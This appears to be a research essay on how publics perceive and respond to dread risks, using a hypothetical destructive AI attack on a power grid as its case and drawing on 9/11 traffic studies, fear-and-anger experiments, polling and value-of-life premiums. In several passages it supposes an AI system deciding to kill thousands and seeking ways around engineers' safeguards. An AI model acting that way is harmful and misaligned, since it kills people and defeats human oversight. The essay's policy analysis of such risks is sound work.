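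People who see AI as dangerous may want more of it in the armed forces. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated AI's risks to society, including job losses, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence.

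Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive of its military use, but found the opposite. With other attitudes held fixed, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support on a seven-point scale. This link was weaker than those for seeing benefits in AI (0.45) and for favouring military force in general (0.17). It was slightly stronger for the fully autonomous weapon than for all six uses together, even though that weapon was the least popular use in every country.

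Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may also expect rival countries to use it, so going without it would seem reckless. Or people who rate AI's risks highly may just think it is powerful, for good or ill. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Alternatively, some people may choose high numbers whatever the question, which would create weak positive links between unrelated answers. Another surprising result fits this explanation. Jungherr and colleagues expected people with more confidence in the international order to see less need for military AI, but those people were more supportive, again with a coefficient of 0.10.

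If the fear of rivals is real, one person could, without contradiction, want a ban on some AI systems and more money for others. After an AI system attacked a power grid, for example, people might want AI removed from the grid's controls and also want the armed forces to have AI that could detect and stop the next attack. A survey that asked only about regulation would miss their support for military AI.

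### Why the largest danger moves people least

Agreeing with a policy in a survey takes less effort than signing a petition or contacting a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages about AI would move Americans to take such actions. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 participants each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

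Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk came last, and were the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

The test only ranked the 18 messages against each other, so a message could come last and still persuade people. The wording of a single message could also change a theme's position. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the position of the mental-health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations and recommend focusing on concrete harms, so it would help if researchers with no stake in that advice repeated the test.

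They argue that existential risk ranked low because people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge an apparent exception, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on the United States and affected public opinion. But viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI disaster. An attack would create them, so the test is a poor guide to which messages would work afterwards.

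Google searches also suggest that particular harms get more attention than general warnings. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several years of well-publicised warnings, then rose in late August 2025 when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People may have searched only out of curiosity, but these stories involved a victim, a product and a company, which gave upset readers something more specific to demand than warnings about extinction do.

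Even a concrete fear may not become political. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. People could do much less for themselves after an attack on the power grid. A household can buy a generator, but it can't change the software that runs the grid. The lack of personal control that makes people dread a hazard may therefore also lead them to turn to the government.

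Broad support for a policy can also have little political effect when people care more about other issues. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A politician who ignored a policy with 86 percent support might lose few votes if almost nobody chose a candidate based on that issue.

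### Which demand, and whom people trust

Nobody has asked people to choose between a ban, licences, a slowdown and armed defence as a response to a destructive AI attack. What would lead people to favour each option therefore has to be inferred from studies of other hazards and of AI today.

A ban should appeal most when people see great danger in something they don't use themselves. Few people would miss the systems that Bullock and colleagues asked about, so they could support a ban without giving up much. A ban on chatbots would take away something many people use. People might also limit a ban to whatever seemed most like the attacker. After someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, people seemed to fear other over-the-counter drugs but not foods, which would have been just as easy to tamper with, according to Slovic and colleagues. Similarly, after an AI attack on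 the power grid, people might want AI removed from power stations and water systems but not from hospitals.

Licensing makes sense to people who want the benefits, distrust the companies and believe someone else can check their work. Aviation shows that licensing can satisfy people who are still afraid. Airliners need official approval before they carry passengers, and people who dread crashes seem content with the level of safety. Public fear helped make flying safer, but much of the improvement came from work inside the industry, such as letting pilots report their own mistakes without punishment. For AI, low trust in both governments and companies may help explain why *independent* standards are so popular, but Quinnipiac didn't test another wording.

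A slowdown suits people who are worried but don't want to give up the technology. Companies may also find these people easier to win back. In the 2023 survey, people who trusted AI companies were less likely than others to support slowing AI, but just as likely to support a ban once Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk. If that pattern held after an attack, reassurance from a trusted company might weaken demand for a slowdown but have little effect on demand for a ban.

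Support for armed defence probably depends more on whether people see an enemy and how much they trust other countries. Jungherr and colleagues found that people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. The links were weak, but they suggest a problem for any proposed ban or slowdown, because people who expect a hostile country to carry on may see restraint at home as dangerous.

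An attack would also change whom people trust, so the same number of deaths and the same dread could lead to different demands. If investigators found that the company running the power grid had ignored warnings about its AI system, people would have good reason to want an outside body to approve such systems in future. If a regulator had approved the system a month before the attack, a licence would look worthless and a ban more sensible. If the system came from a laboratory in a hostile country, many people might want better defences first.

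## What did people do and demand after the September 2001 attacks?

No public has yet faced a destructive AI attack, so the closest evidence comes from terrorism. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, about as many as the hypothetical midwinter attack on a power grid. The attacks were deliberate, more attackers might have been in hiding, and researchers and pollsters followed the public's reaction for years.

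In 2001, however, the weapon and the attacker were separate. Americans could fear flying and be angry at al-Qaeda, and hardly anyone wanted to ban airliners. In an AI attack, the AI would be both, so people would fear and blame the same system. The hijackers were also foreigners who offered Americans nothing, whereas an AI attacker might come from an American company whose other products people use every day. How Americans treated flying is therefore the better guide to whether people would avoid AI, and what they wanted done about terrorists is the better guide to whom they would want to punish.

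### Driving instead of flying

Gigerenzer suspected that the attacks had killed people indirectly, by leading some Americans to drive rather than fly even though driving is more dangerous. His first study, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, covered the last three months of 2001 and estimated 353 extra road deaths. In 2006 he extended the analysis to a full year.

No records show who gave up a flight and took the car, so he had to look for the switch in national totals. Air passengers travelled 20 percent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 percent fewer in November and 12 percent fewer in December. Driving changed as follows, compared with the same months of the previous year:

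| Period | All roads | Rural interstate highways |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

Driving grew most on rural interstates, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, and the extra growth disappeared after about a year.

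To estimate the extra deaths, Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal road crashes in each month with that month's average for 1996 to 2000, when the numbers had been very steady. Every month from October 2001 to September 2002 exceeded its average. After a small correction for the months before the attacks, he counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

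His figures only partly fit the explanation. The extra crashes averaged about 106 a month in late 2001 but 132 a month in the next nine months, when the extra driving on rural interstates had already shrunk. The total also looks too large, because 125 extra crashes a month is about 4 percent of the usual 3,000 or so, while growth in driving rose by only about 2 percentage points. If each extra mile was as dangerous as an average mile, the extra driving explains only about half of the extra crashes.

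### Fear, stress or airport queues?

*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reviews the dispute over driving after the attacks. In 2009, Su and colleagues argued that Americans hadn't driven unusually far. Monthly driving grew by an average of 2.91 percent year on year between 1970 and 2004, so growth of 2.9 percent in late 2001 was ordinary. They found no significant national rise in road deaths, but they did find one in the Northeast, where police also issued more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They concluded that stress had made people near the attacks drive worse.

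Officials can try to prevent crashes by telling people that flying is safer than driving, but that won't help someone who is driving to work as usual and can't concentrate.

Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with an analysis of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving increased by an average of 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving increased somewhat more in states closer to New York, but much more in states with many miles of highway or many cars per person. Road deaths increased where driving had increased, whether or not the state was near New York.

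This is good evidence that stress was not the whole explanation, but stress may still have contributed. Discover's *Terrorism Linked to Traffic Accidents* describes research in Israel that found a 69 percent rise in traffic deaths three days after attacks that killed more than ten people. If Americans drove both more and worse, that would also explain why the extra miles seem to account for only half of the American crashes.

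Inconvenience may also have caused the extra driving, since new security checks made flying slower. But the checks stayed and the extra driving faded after a year, so inconvenience probably wasn't the main reason unless people got used to it. A critique with the same title as Gigerenzer's first article, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, raises the question in its subtitle of whether the study is an example of the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what individuals did from totals for a whole population. National totals can't show that the people who stopped flying were the ones who drove and died. Some Americans very probably switched from flying to driving, but 1,595 is an estimate of all the extra traffic deaths that year, and fear of flying may have caused only some of them.

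### Madrid and London

In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that Spaniards then avoided trains, as Americans had avoided planes, but only for about two months. Road traffic and fatal road accidents fell instead of rising. Spaniards may have been less inclined to drive than Americans because they relied less on cars and had better public transport. They had also lived through decades of bombings, so this attack may have alarmed them less.

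Londoners also had long experience of bombings, but some seem to have switched from the underground to bicycles after four bombs on public transport killed 52 people in July 2005. Ayton and colleagues compared travel in the city with forecasts based on earlier years. Over the next nine months, people made 7.1 percent fewer underground journeys than expected, while a survey of main roads counted 10.6 percent more cyclists. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists than expected were killed or injured, an increase of 15.4 percent. Car casualties did not rise. Driving into central London was expensive and parking was scarce, so cycling was the practical alternative for many people.

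The cost of avoiding something depends on what people do instead. If people switch $N$ trips from a form of transport with death rate $r_{\text{old}}$ to one with death rate $r_{\text{new}}$, then

$$\text{extra deaths} = N\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

In 2004, London had about 153 deaths per billion cycling trips and 9 per billion Underground trips, so a million trips switched from the Underground to cycling would add about 0.14 deaths. Most of the 214 extra casualties were therefore probably injuries. If deaths made up their usual share of cyclist casualties, about one of the 214 was a death.

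After an AI attack, people could most easily give up the AI products they choose for themselves, such as chatbots, even if these had nothing to do with the attack. Those who no longer trusted the power grid might buy petrol generators, which can fill a house with carbon monoxide. Avoiding an AI system would cause more deaths if the system was safer than the human alternative and fewer if it was more dangerous, so the effect would vary between uses of AI. This is an inference from transport.

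Some people would probably carry on as usual. During the wave of attacks in Israel that began in 2000, foreign tourists stayed away from Israeli hotels, but Israelis kept going almost as often as before. Israelis may have become less afraid through experience, or may have seen little point in avoiding hotels when they already lived with the danger. Workers who use AI all day might likewise keep using it while occasional users stopped.

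Regulators can also push people towards something riskier. After a train crash at Hatfield in October 2000, the British rail regulator imposed speed limits that caused long delays. Some critics said frustrated passengers travelled by road instead, and that more people died as a result. An order to remove AI from hospitals or power stations could also increase risk if the replacement was worse and staff had little practice with it.

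### An experiment on fear and anger

People can be both afraid and angry after an attack, and the two emotions may lead them to want different things. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* with 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, drawn from a nationally representative panel whose members answered surveys at home through their televisions.

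*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment, run between 10 and 29 November 2001, in which researchers randomly assigned each person to feel angry, afraid or sad. Participants first wrote about what made them feel that way about the attacks, in enough detail that a reader might feel it too. Then they saw a picture and heard an audio clip. These were about people celebrating the attacks in an Arab country for the anger group, a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism for the fear group, and a pregnant widow mourning her husband for the sadness group.

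Everyone then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that each of eight things would happen to them and to the average American in the next year. Five concerned terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack or travelling less than usual, and three were ordinary risks, such as catching flu. People made to feel afraid gave higher estimates and planned more precautions than people made to feel angry. Participants who were already more afraid or more angry before the experiment differed in the same way. Women saw more risk than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 percent of that gap.

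After the attacks, people gave very high estimates of their risk from terrorism. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), they put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20 percent and the average American's at 48 percent. People who lived farther from New York gave only slightly lower estimates of their own risk (a correlation of −0.10). An AI attack on one region's power grid could therefore make people across the country feel at risk.

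*Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (Carpenter, 2003) reports that anger increased support for deporting foreigners with invalid visas, while fear led people to favour more conciliatory foreign policies. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for people's political views.

The clips differed in content as well as in the emotion they were meant to evoke, which leaves some doubt about how much of the effect came from emotion alone. Someone who has just seen foreigners celebrating mass murder may want stricter deportation because of what the clip showed, even without feeling angrier. The experiment also had no neutral group, because the researchers thought nobody could feel neutral about the attacks. It therefore shows a gap between fear and anger, but not how much of that gap came from fear raising the estimates and how much from anger lowering them.

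Anger seems to make people look for someone to blame. Small, Lerner and Fischhoff (2006), in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, counted the causes that participants mentioned while writing about their feelings. Seventy-three percent of the angry group named at least one cause, compared with 37 percent of the frightened group and 33 percent of the sad group. Across the angry and sad groups, about three quarters of the causes were the terrorists, 7 percent were the US government and 4 percent were lax security. After an AI attack, the company, the operator and the regulator would probably get a much larger share of the blame, because people are used to holding them responsible for what machines do.

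### Punishing a culprit or restricting a technology

Anger may be a more common reaction to terrorism than fear. In *Terrified or Enraged?*, Wayne (2023) showed 5,499 American adults either a made-up news report of a terrorist attack, which most of them would have taken as real, or a nonpolitical story. Among those who read about an attack and got no further prompting, 62 percent reported more anger than fear, and 18 percent reported more fear than anger.

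Wayne then had other groups write about what made them angry or afraid about terrorism. Both emotions increased support for retaliation, though the evidence for anger was weaker. Anger made people more likely to want retaliation as punishment, while fear only made them more likely to want to stop the attackers from striking again. The difference between the two emotions' effects was not statistically significant, perhaps because writing about anger also made people more afraid.

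Neither emotion affected support for conciliation, which conflicts with the 2003 experiment. *United or Divided?*, a study of Israeli opinion during the war that began in October 2023, cites several studies in which fear reduced support for military action, so Wayne's result may be the exception. But the attacks also differed, since frightened Americans in 2001 had reason to fear a war, while Wayne's participants read about an attack that had killed at least two people.

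If these findings carry over to AI, angry people would want to punish somebody. They might demand that executives go to prison, that the company pay damages or close, or that the government strike back if the system came from a hostile country. Frightened people would want to prevent another attack, for instance by switching off similar systems or requiring permission to run them. A law against advanced AI would ease fear more than anger, since it wouldn't punish those responsible for the deaths.

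Angry people may also see less need for such a law. In the 2003 experiment, angry participants thought further attacks were easier to prevent. Fischhoff warned that people who let themselves become angry may exaggerate the chances that anti-terrorism programmes will succeed (quoted in Medical News Today, 2005). Anger could likewise make the public too confident in an AI defence system.

Anger and fear may be harder to separate after an AI attack. Giner-Sorolla and Maitner's *Angry at the unjust, scared of the powerful* links anger at terrorists to their injustice and fear of them to their power. An AI system that had killed thousands would seem powerful, but people might disagree about whether software can be unjust. Those who thought it couldn't might be angry at its makers and afraid of the technology, much as Americans were angry at al-Qaeda and afraid of flying. People who did consider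 the system unjust might want it destroyed, which would satisfy both their anger and their fear.

Anger can also increase support for restrictions when there is no attacker. In an experiment with 1,072 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, Renström and Bäck (*Emotions during the Covid‐19 pandemic*, 2021) found that fear and anger both predicted support for measures to limit its spread. People who are angry at an AI company might therefore support a ban as well as a prosecution, especially if they think a ban would hurt the company.

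Party loyalty affects anger too. In Wayne's experiment, Republicans were less angry than Democrats after an attack by white nationalists and angrier after one by jihadists. If Americans came to associate AI companies with one party, that party's supporters might blame the software or a foreign enemy after an AI attack, and the other party's supporters might blame the companies.

### How fast the worry faded

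Gallup has repeatedly asked Americans whether they worry that they or a family member will become a victim of terrorism. The figures in the table come from Gallup's *Terrorism*, except the last, which comes from its *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026).

| Poll | Very or somewhat worried |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | 24% |
| 11 September 2001 | 58% |
| 21–22 September 2001 | 49% |
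| 5–6 October 2001 | 59% |
| 19–21 October 2001 | 43% |
| 2–4 November 2001 | 39% |
| 26–27 November 2001 | 35% |
| March 2002 | 45% |
| September 2002 | 38% |
| December 2015 | 51% |
| August 2026 | 37% |

About two thirds of the increase in worry since April 2000 had disappeared within eleven weeks of the attacks. The rest seems to have lasted for 25 years, with increases when terrorism returned to the news. According to Cato Unbound, Burns and Slovic's simulations predicted that fear would rise quickly and fall slowly. The polls only partly match this prediction, because fear fell quickly at first and then almost stopped falling.

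How much worry lasted depends on the baseline. The 24 percent in 2000 was the lowest figure before the attacks, but Gallup's five polls from 1995 to 2000 averaged 34 percent. Compared with that average, worry was nearly back to normal by the end of November 2001. However, some of the earlier polls followed other attacks, such as the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, so the average probably overstates worry in a quiet year.

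Measured concern depended on the question asked. The share who thought further terrorism was likely rose from 66 percent in late September to 85 percent in mid-October. It was still 74 percent in early November, when only 39 percent were worried about themselves or their families. The Cato Institute found that concern dropped within months and then levelled off on some questions, but stayed near its 2001 level for about 15 years on others. A pollster who asked only about personal worry after an AI attack could therefore conclude too soon that the public was no longer concerned.

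People also avoided flying less than they said they would. A few days after the attacks, 43 percent of Americans said they were less willing to fly, but passenger miles in October were down only 20 percent. In 2021, 26 percent still said they were less willing to fly. Some of them probably disliked flying but flew anyway.

### The rules that stayed

The main American laws responding to the attacks came after public worry had started to fall. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001. On 19 November he signed the law that created the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers. By then, a little over a third of Americans were worried about becoming victims of terrorism. The law that created the Department of Homeland Security followed a year later.

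These rules and agencies lasted much longer than the peak of fear. Congress had set many of the Patriot Act's new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made most of them permanent. Gallup's *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* reports that in June 2009, with worry down to 36 percent, most people still thought the security measures introduced after the attacks should stay. Some may have been calmer because of those measures, which would be a reason to keep them.

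A policy can also continue after losing much of its public support. In November 2001, only 9 percent of Americans thought sending troops to Afghanistan was a mistake. By February 2014, 49 percent called it a mistake and 48 percent disagreed, but the last troops did not leave until August 2021.

If an AI attack had a similar aftermath, governments might make the most lasting rules within about a year, and the first of them within weeks. They would still know little about the attack, since investigators might be working out what the system had done and whether any copies remained. An expiry date would give legislators a reason to review the rules, but they may simply renew what they passed in a hurry, as happened with the Patriot Act.

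American politics has changed since 2001 in ways that could slow such laws. Within days of the September 11 attacks, 88 percent of Americans were confident that the government could protect them from terrorism. In August 2026, 55 percent were confident, including 78 percent of Republicans but 29 percent of Democrats. Many people might want strict rules after an AI attack and still oppose giving new powers to a president they distrust.

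## Is dread out of proportion to the danger?

In November 2001, Americans greatly overestimated their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year. But fear can reflect more than an estimate of risk. Someone can know that car crashes will probably kill more people next year than terrorists will, and still want the government to do more about terrorists. Whether the fear is out of proportion therefore depends on what we measure it against.

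Comparisons of dread with danger usually measure danger in deaths. Friedman, writing during Donald Trump's first term, noted that extreme weather caused by global warming may already kill more Americans than terrorists do, yet voters consistently put climate change near the bottom of their priorities. People may be misjudging the danger, or they may be judging it by something other than deaths.

### Mistakes or values?

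Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who coined "probability neglect", mostly favours the first explanation. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he lists mental shortcuts and social pressures that inflate public fear. He wants experts insulated from politics to set safety rules by cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a rule costs with the value of the harm it prevents. Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008) quotes Sunstein's advice to officials when the public fears something very unlikely: "Change the subject". Even reassurance can make people more worried, because it keeps them thinking about the danger.

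*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* applies similar reasoning to terrorism. After an attack, people predictably demand a substantial government response, even if the remaining risk doesn't warrant one. Officials also tend to act just to be doing something, especially when they can get credit for it. After an AI attack, a minister who quickly shut down a prominent system might be more popular than one who waited for the investigators' findings.

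The best evidence for Sunstein's view is that people often barely respond to the odds, as in the electric-shock experiment, and it is hard to think of a value that would justify ignoring them.

Slovic has long argued that death counts leave out things people are right to care about. In the 1987 *Science* article, he wrote that laypeople sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and reflects legitimate concerns. Suppose two factories each kill ten people a year. One kills well-paid workers who knew the danger, and the other kills neighbours who gain nothing from it. Someone who wants the second factory made safer first is making a judgment about consent and fairness, and counting deaths can't prove that judgment wrong.

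People may have a more practical reason to fear risks that could kill many at once. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, simulated populations that lost the same number of people either all at once or gradually. The sudden loss did more damage to the population over time, particularly when it killed children and young adults, who would otherwise have had children. Bodemer and colleagues conclude that fearing sudden disasters more can be a sensible strategy. That makes sense for a small band of people, but 3,000 deaths are less than a thousandth of one percent of a country of 340 million, so the effect on future population size gives Americans little reason to fear an attack of that size more than 3,000 separate deaths.

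Slovic's map includes gut-level dread among the qualities of a hazard. This creates a difficulty, because if feeling dread were a reason to treat a hazard as worse, no fear could ever be excessive. Consent and fairness avoid this problem, because people can argue about them without mentioning how afraid they are. But the rating scales don't show how much extra weight an involuntary death deserves. It could be 10 percent more than a voluntary one or, as Starr's figures implied, a thousand times more.

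In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Yale law professor Dan Kahan recalls the debate with Sunstein and objects that Sunstein's theory can't explain why members of the public disagree with one another about risks. If everyone used the same faulty shortcuts, they should mostly err in the same direction.

Kahan's explanation builds on cultural theory, which ties people's fears to their view of how society should work. After a school shooting, people with egalitarian views tend to picture the dead children and become more worried about guns. People with hierarchical or individualist views tend to picture teachers whom the law had barred from bringing guns, and become more worried about gun control. Kahan argues that these emotions help people recognise a threat to what they value. In his account, people also care about what a law would express. Someone who objects to leaving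 nuclear waste for future generations won't be satisfied by an estimate of the odds that those generations will find a way to deal with it.

Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues tested this account against Sunstein's by asking people about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices. About 80 percent had heard little or nothing about it, but nearly 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings explained more of the differences in opinion among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and among those who were given information before answering. If emotion were a substitute for information, it should have mattered most to the people who knew least.

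This finding is a problem for the idea that people will calm down and agree once they have the facts. But it doesn't show that people's emotional judgments are sound, since those who learn more may just get better at defending what they already felt. Kahan doesn't consider the study conclusive.

Slovic and Kahan were largely on the same side of this debate, which began with *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a critique of Sunstein that they co-wrote. After Sunstein replied, Kahan and Slovic answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that worldviews also pervade experts' judgments of risk, and that democracies can't simply dismiss public fears as errors. Experts may know more about how many people a hazard kills, but Kahan argues that they have no special insight into which values the law should express.

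A fear can express values and still be a bad basis for law. Kahan discusses patients who worry about catching HIV from an infected surgeon but calmly accept much larger surgical risks. In his view, their fear expresses disapproval of the groups they associate with AIDS. He accepts that people can criticise an emotion by criticising the values behind it. He also accepts that people of every outlook want protection from disease, environmental catastrophe and attack, and that the law can't provide it if it relies on false beliefs.

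*Fear of Democracy* also suggests that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that cost-benefit analysis keeps fights over values out of the law. If every safety rule becomes a contest over whose idea of the good society the state endorses, the losers will see the rule as an insult.

Sunstein seems right about the factual part of fear. For example, whether a hostile system has left copies behind doesn't depend on anyone's values, and investigators are better placed than the public to find out. But they can't use expertise in computer science to determine how much to spend on preventing a death that the victim never agreed to risk. Economists have tried asking the public that question.

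### What people will pay to prevent a dreaded death

The standard measure is the value of preventing a fatality, also called the value of a statistical life. *Valuation of Health Risks* gives the example of a screening programme that people would pay an average of $100 for. If it lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, then

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{willingness to pay}}{\text{reduction in risk}} = \frac{\$100}{1/10{,}000} = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

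10,000 people would pay $1 million, or $100 each, for a programme expected to save one of them. If they would pay $150 each for the same reduction in a more dreaded risk, the premium for dread would be 50 percent.

Governments have used premiums like this for cancer. According to *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (2016), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing a cancer death twice as highly as preventing a road death, and the European Commission recommended valuing it 1.5 times as highly. The premium was mainly meant to reflect the long illness before death and the dread of knowing that death is coming. The HSE adopted its figure when research to check it was only planned.

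In Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues' *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life*, 500 Swedes aged 50 to 74 valued protection from several causes of death. In an early version of the results, they valued protection from cancer 26 to 76 percent more than protection from road accidents. But they valued it no more than protection from sudden cardiac arrest, which involves no long illness. They also would pay more to avoid a cancer that kills soon after diagnosis than one that kills slowly. Neither result fits the official explanation well. The premium over road accidents may instead reflect that people in this age group think more about fatal diseases than about car crashes.

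People may pay more to prevent a kind of death they dread less if they think it is more likely to happen to them. For example, a daily driver who rarely takes the train may be horrified by the thought of dying in a train fire but worry more about dying in a car crash. In *Dread risks*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) therefore set out to estimate the effects of dread and personal risk separately. Their work is relevant to AI because an attack could be terrifying even if most people think it is unlikely to kill them.

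None of these studies measured a premium for deaths in an attack by an AI system. Cancer is a poor stand-in because its victims die one at a time and nobody intends to kill them. The method may also miss much of what people want from governments. In *Does the Cause of Death Matter*, Alberini and Ščasný (2010) had people choose between options for reducing the risk of death, and the results led them to ask whether values based on private protection severely understate what a society would pay for public safety.

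In the Swedish survey, people also paid about 17 percent more for a measure that eliminated a risk than for one that only reduced it. If this applies to AI, a ban may appeal partly because it seems to remove the danger completely, even if a licensing system would prevent nearly as many deaths.

Still, the premiums for cancer are small compared with some differences in how people feel about hazards. If a government spent 50 times as much per life saved on preventing AI attacks as on road safety, a premium of 100 percent would justify spending only twice as much. The government would need another reason for the rest, such as the damage an attack would do beyond the deaths, or a belief that future attacks could be far larger.

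### No baseline for AI

The probability of an attack matters much more than the premium. Suppose a safety rule costs $C$ a year, an attack would kill $N$ people, preventing an ordinary death is worth $v$, and people count a dreaded death $k$ times as much. Considering only deaths, the rule is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by at least

$$\Delta p = \frac{C}{k\,v\,N}$$

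These are the results for a rule that costs $1 billion a year, with $v$ set at $10 million:

| Deaths in the attack | Reduction needed, no dread premium | Reduction needed, dreaded deaths count double |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.3 percentage points | 1.7 percentage points |
| 300,000 | 0.033 percentage points | 0.017 percentage points |

Counting each dreaded death as two deaths cuts the reduction needed by half, while a death toll 100 times higher makes it 100 times smaller. So people who argue about whether the public dreads AI too much may really disagree about how likely an attack is and how many people it could kill.

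For nuclear power, engineers could at least estimate how often pumps and valves fail, work out which combinations of failures would release radiation, and calculate the odds of a disaster. Many people disputed the results, but anyone could compare the Reactor Safety Study's worst credible accident with the much deadlier ones that many laypeople expected.

Engineers can estimate a pump's chance of failure from records of past failures, but nobody can do the same for a destructive AI attack. The attack would need a system capable of it, a decision by that system to attack, and safeguards that fail to stop it in time. If reasonable people put each of these chances anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, their combined estimates run from one in a million to one in eight, and there are no failure records to narrow the range. Unlike a pump, a hostile system might also look for ways around the engineers'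 precautions.

The lack of attacks so far is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of an attack had been 20 percent in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release, there would still have been a 41 percent chance of seeing none ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). AI systems have also changed so much that the early years are a poor guide to the next one. But this isn't evidence that the danger is large, because we would also expect to have seen no attacks if the chance of one were one in a million.

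Experts do publish estimates, but mostly of a different event. An essay in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist, a British magazine, collected several:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts surveyed in 2023 (median) | 5% | Superintelligent AI, if achieved, causes extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 30 years, without strong regulation |
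| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | well below 1% | AI wipes out humanity |

The estimates cover different outcomes, periods and conditions, so averaging them wouldn't make sense. A destructive AI attack, as defined here, ends with people stopping the system. Such an attack could be much more likely than extinction, since a system might be able to kill thousands without being able to defeat everyone. But the estimates in the table don't show how much more likely it is.

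Even after a first attack, nobody could calculate a reliable rate from that one event. The public might expect another within months, while the company might call the first a freak accident, and nobody could prove either wrong from the death count alone.

### Experts who worry less, and insiders who worry more

When there are no statistics, people often use expert opinion as the baseline. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compared the 1,100 Germans who had rated statements about the future of AI with 119 academic experts who rated the same ones. These are the averages, on scales from −100 to +100:

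| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more to happen with AI than the public did, and they saw it as less risky and more useful. However, the public gave higher odds than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control.

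The experts also gave risk less weight when they judged overall value. If $R$ is the risk a person sees, $B$ the benefit and $V$ the overall value, the two fitted equations are

$$V_{\text{experts}} \approx -10.1 + 0.62\,B - 0.20\,R$$

$$V_{\text{public}} \approx -3.6 + 0.70\,B - 0.36\,R$$

On average, the experts judge AI more positively than the public does because the two groups see different amounts of risk and benefit. Ten extra points of perceived risk lower the public's judgment by 3.6 points and the experts' by 2. This smaller weight on risk makes the experts more positive, but the lower constant in their equation cancels it out. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation therefore gives a value of about −20, almost exactly the public's own.

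That makes the disagreement look more factual, but the experts could still be wrong. Researchers in the 1970s could check experts' risk ratings against estimated deaths, but there is nothing similar to check AI ratings against. The survey also asked participants about risk to themselves, and an AI researcher may have less reason than a clerk or a translator to expect personal harm. About 78 percent of the experts were men, compared with fewer than half of the public, and women often report seeing more risk than men. Many of the experts were recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

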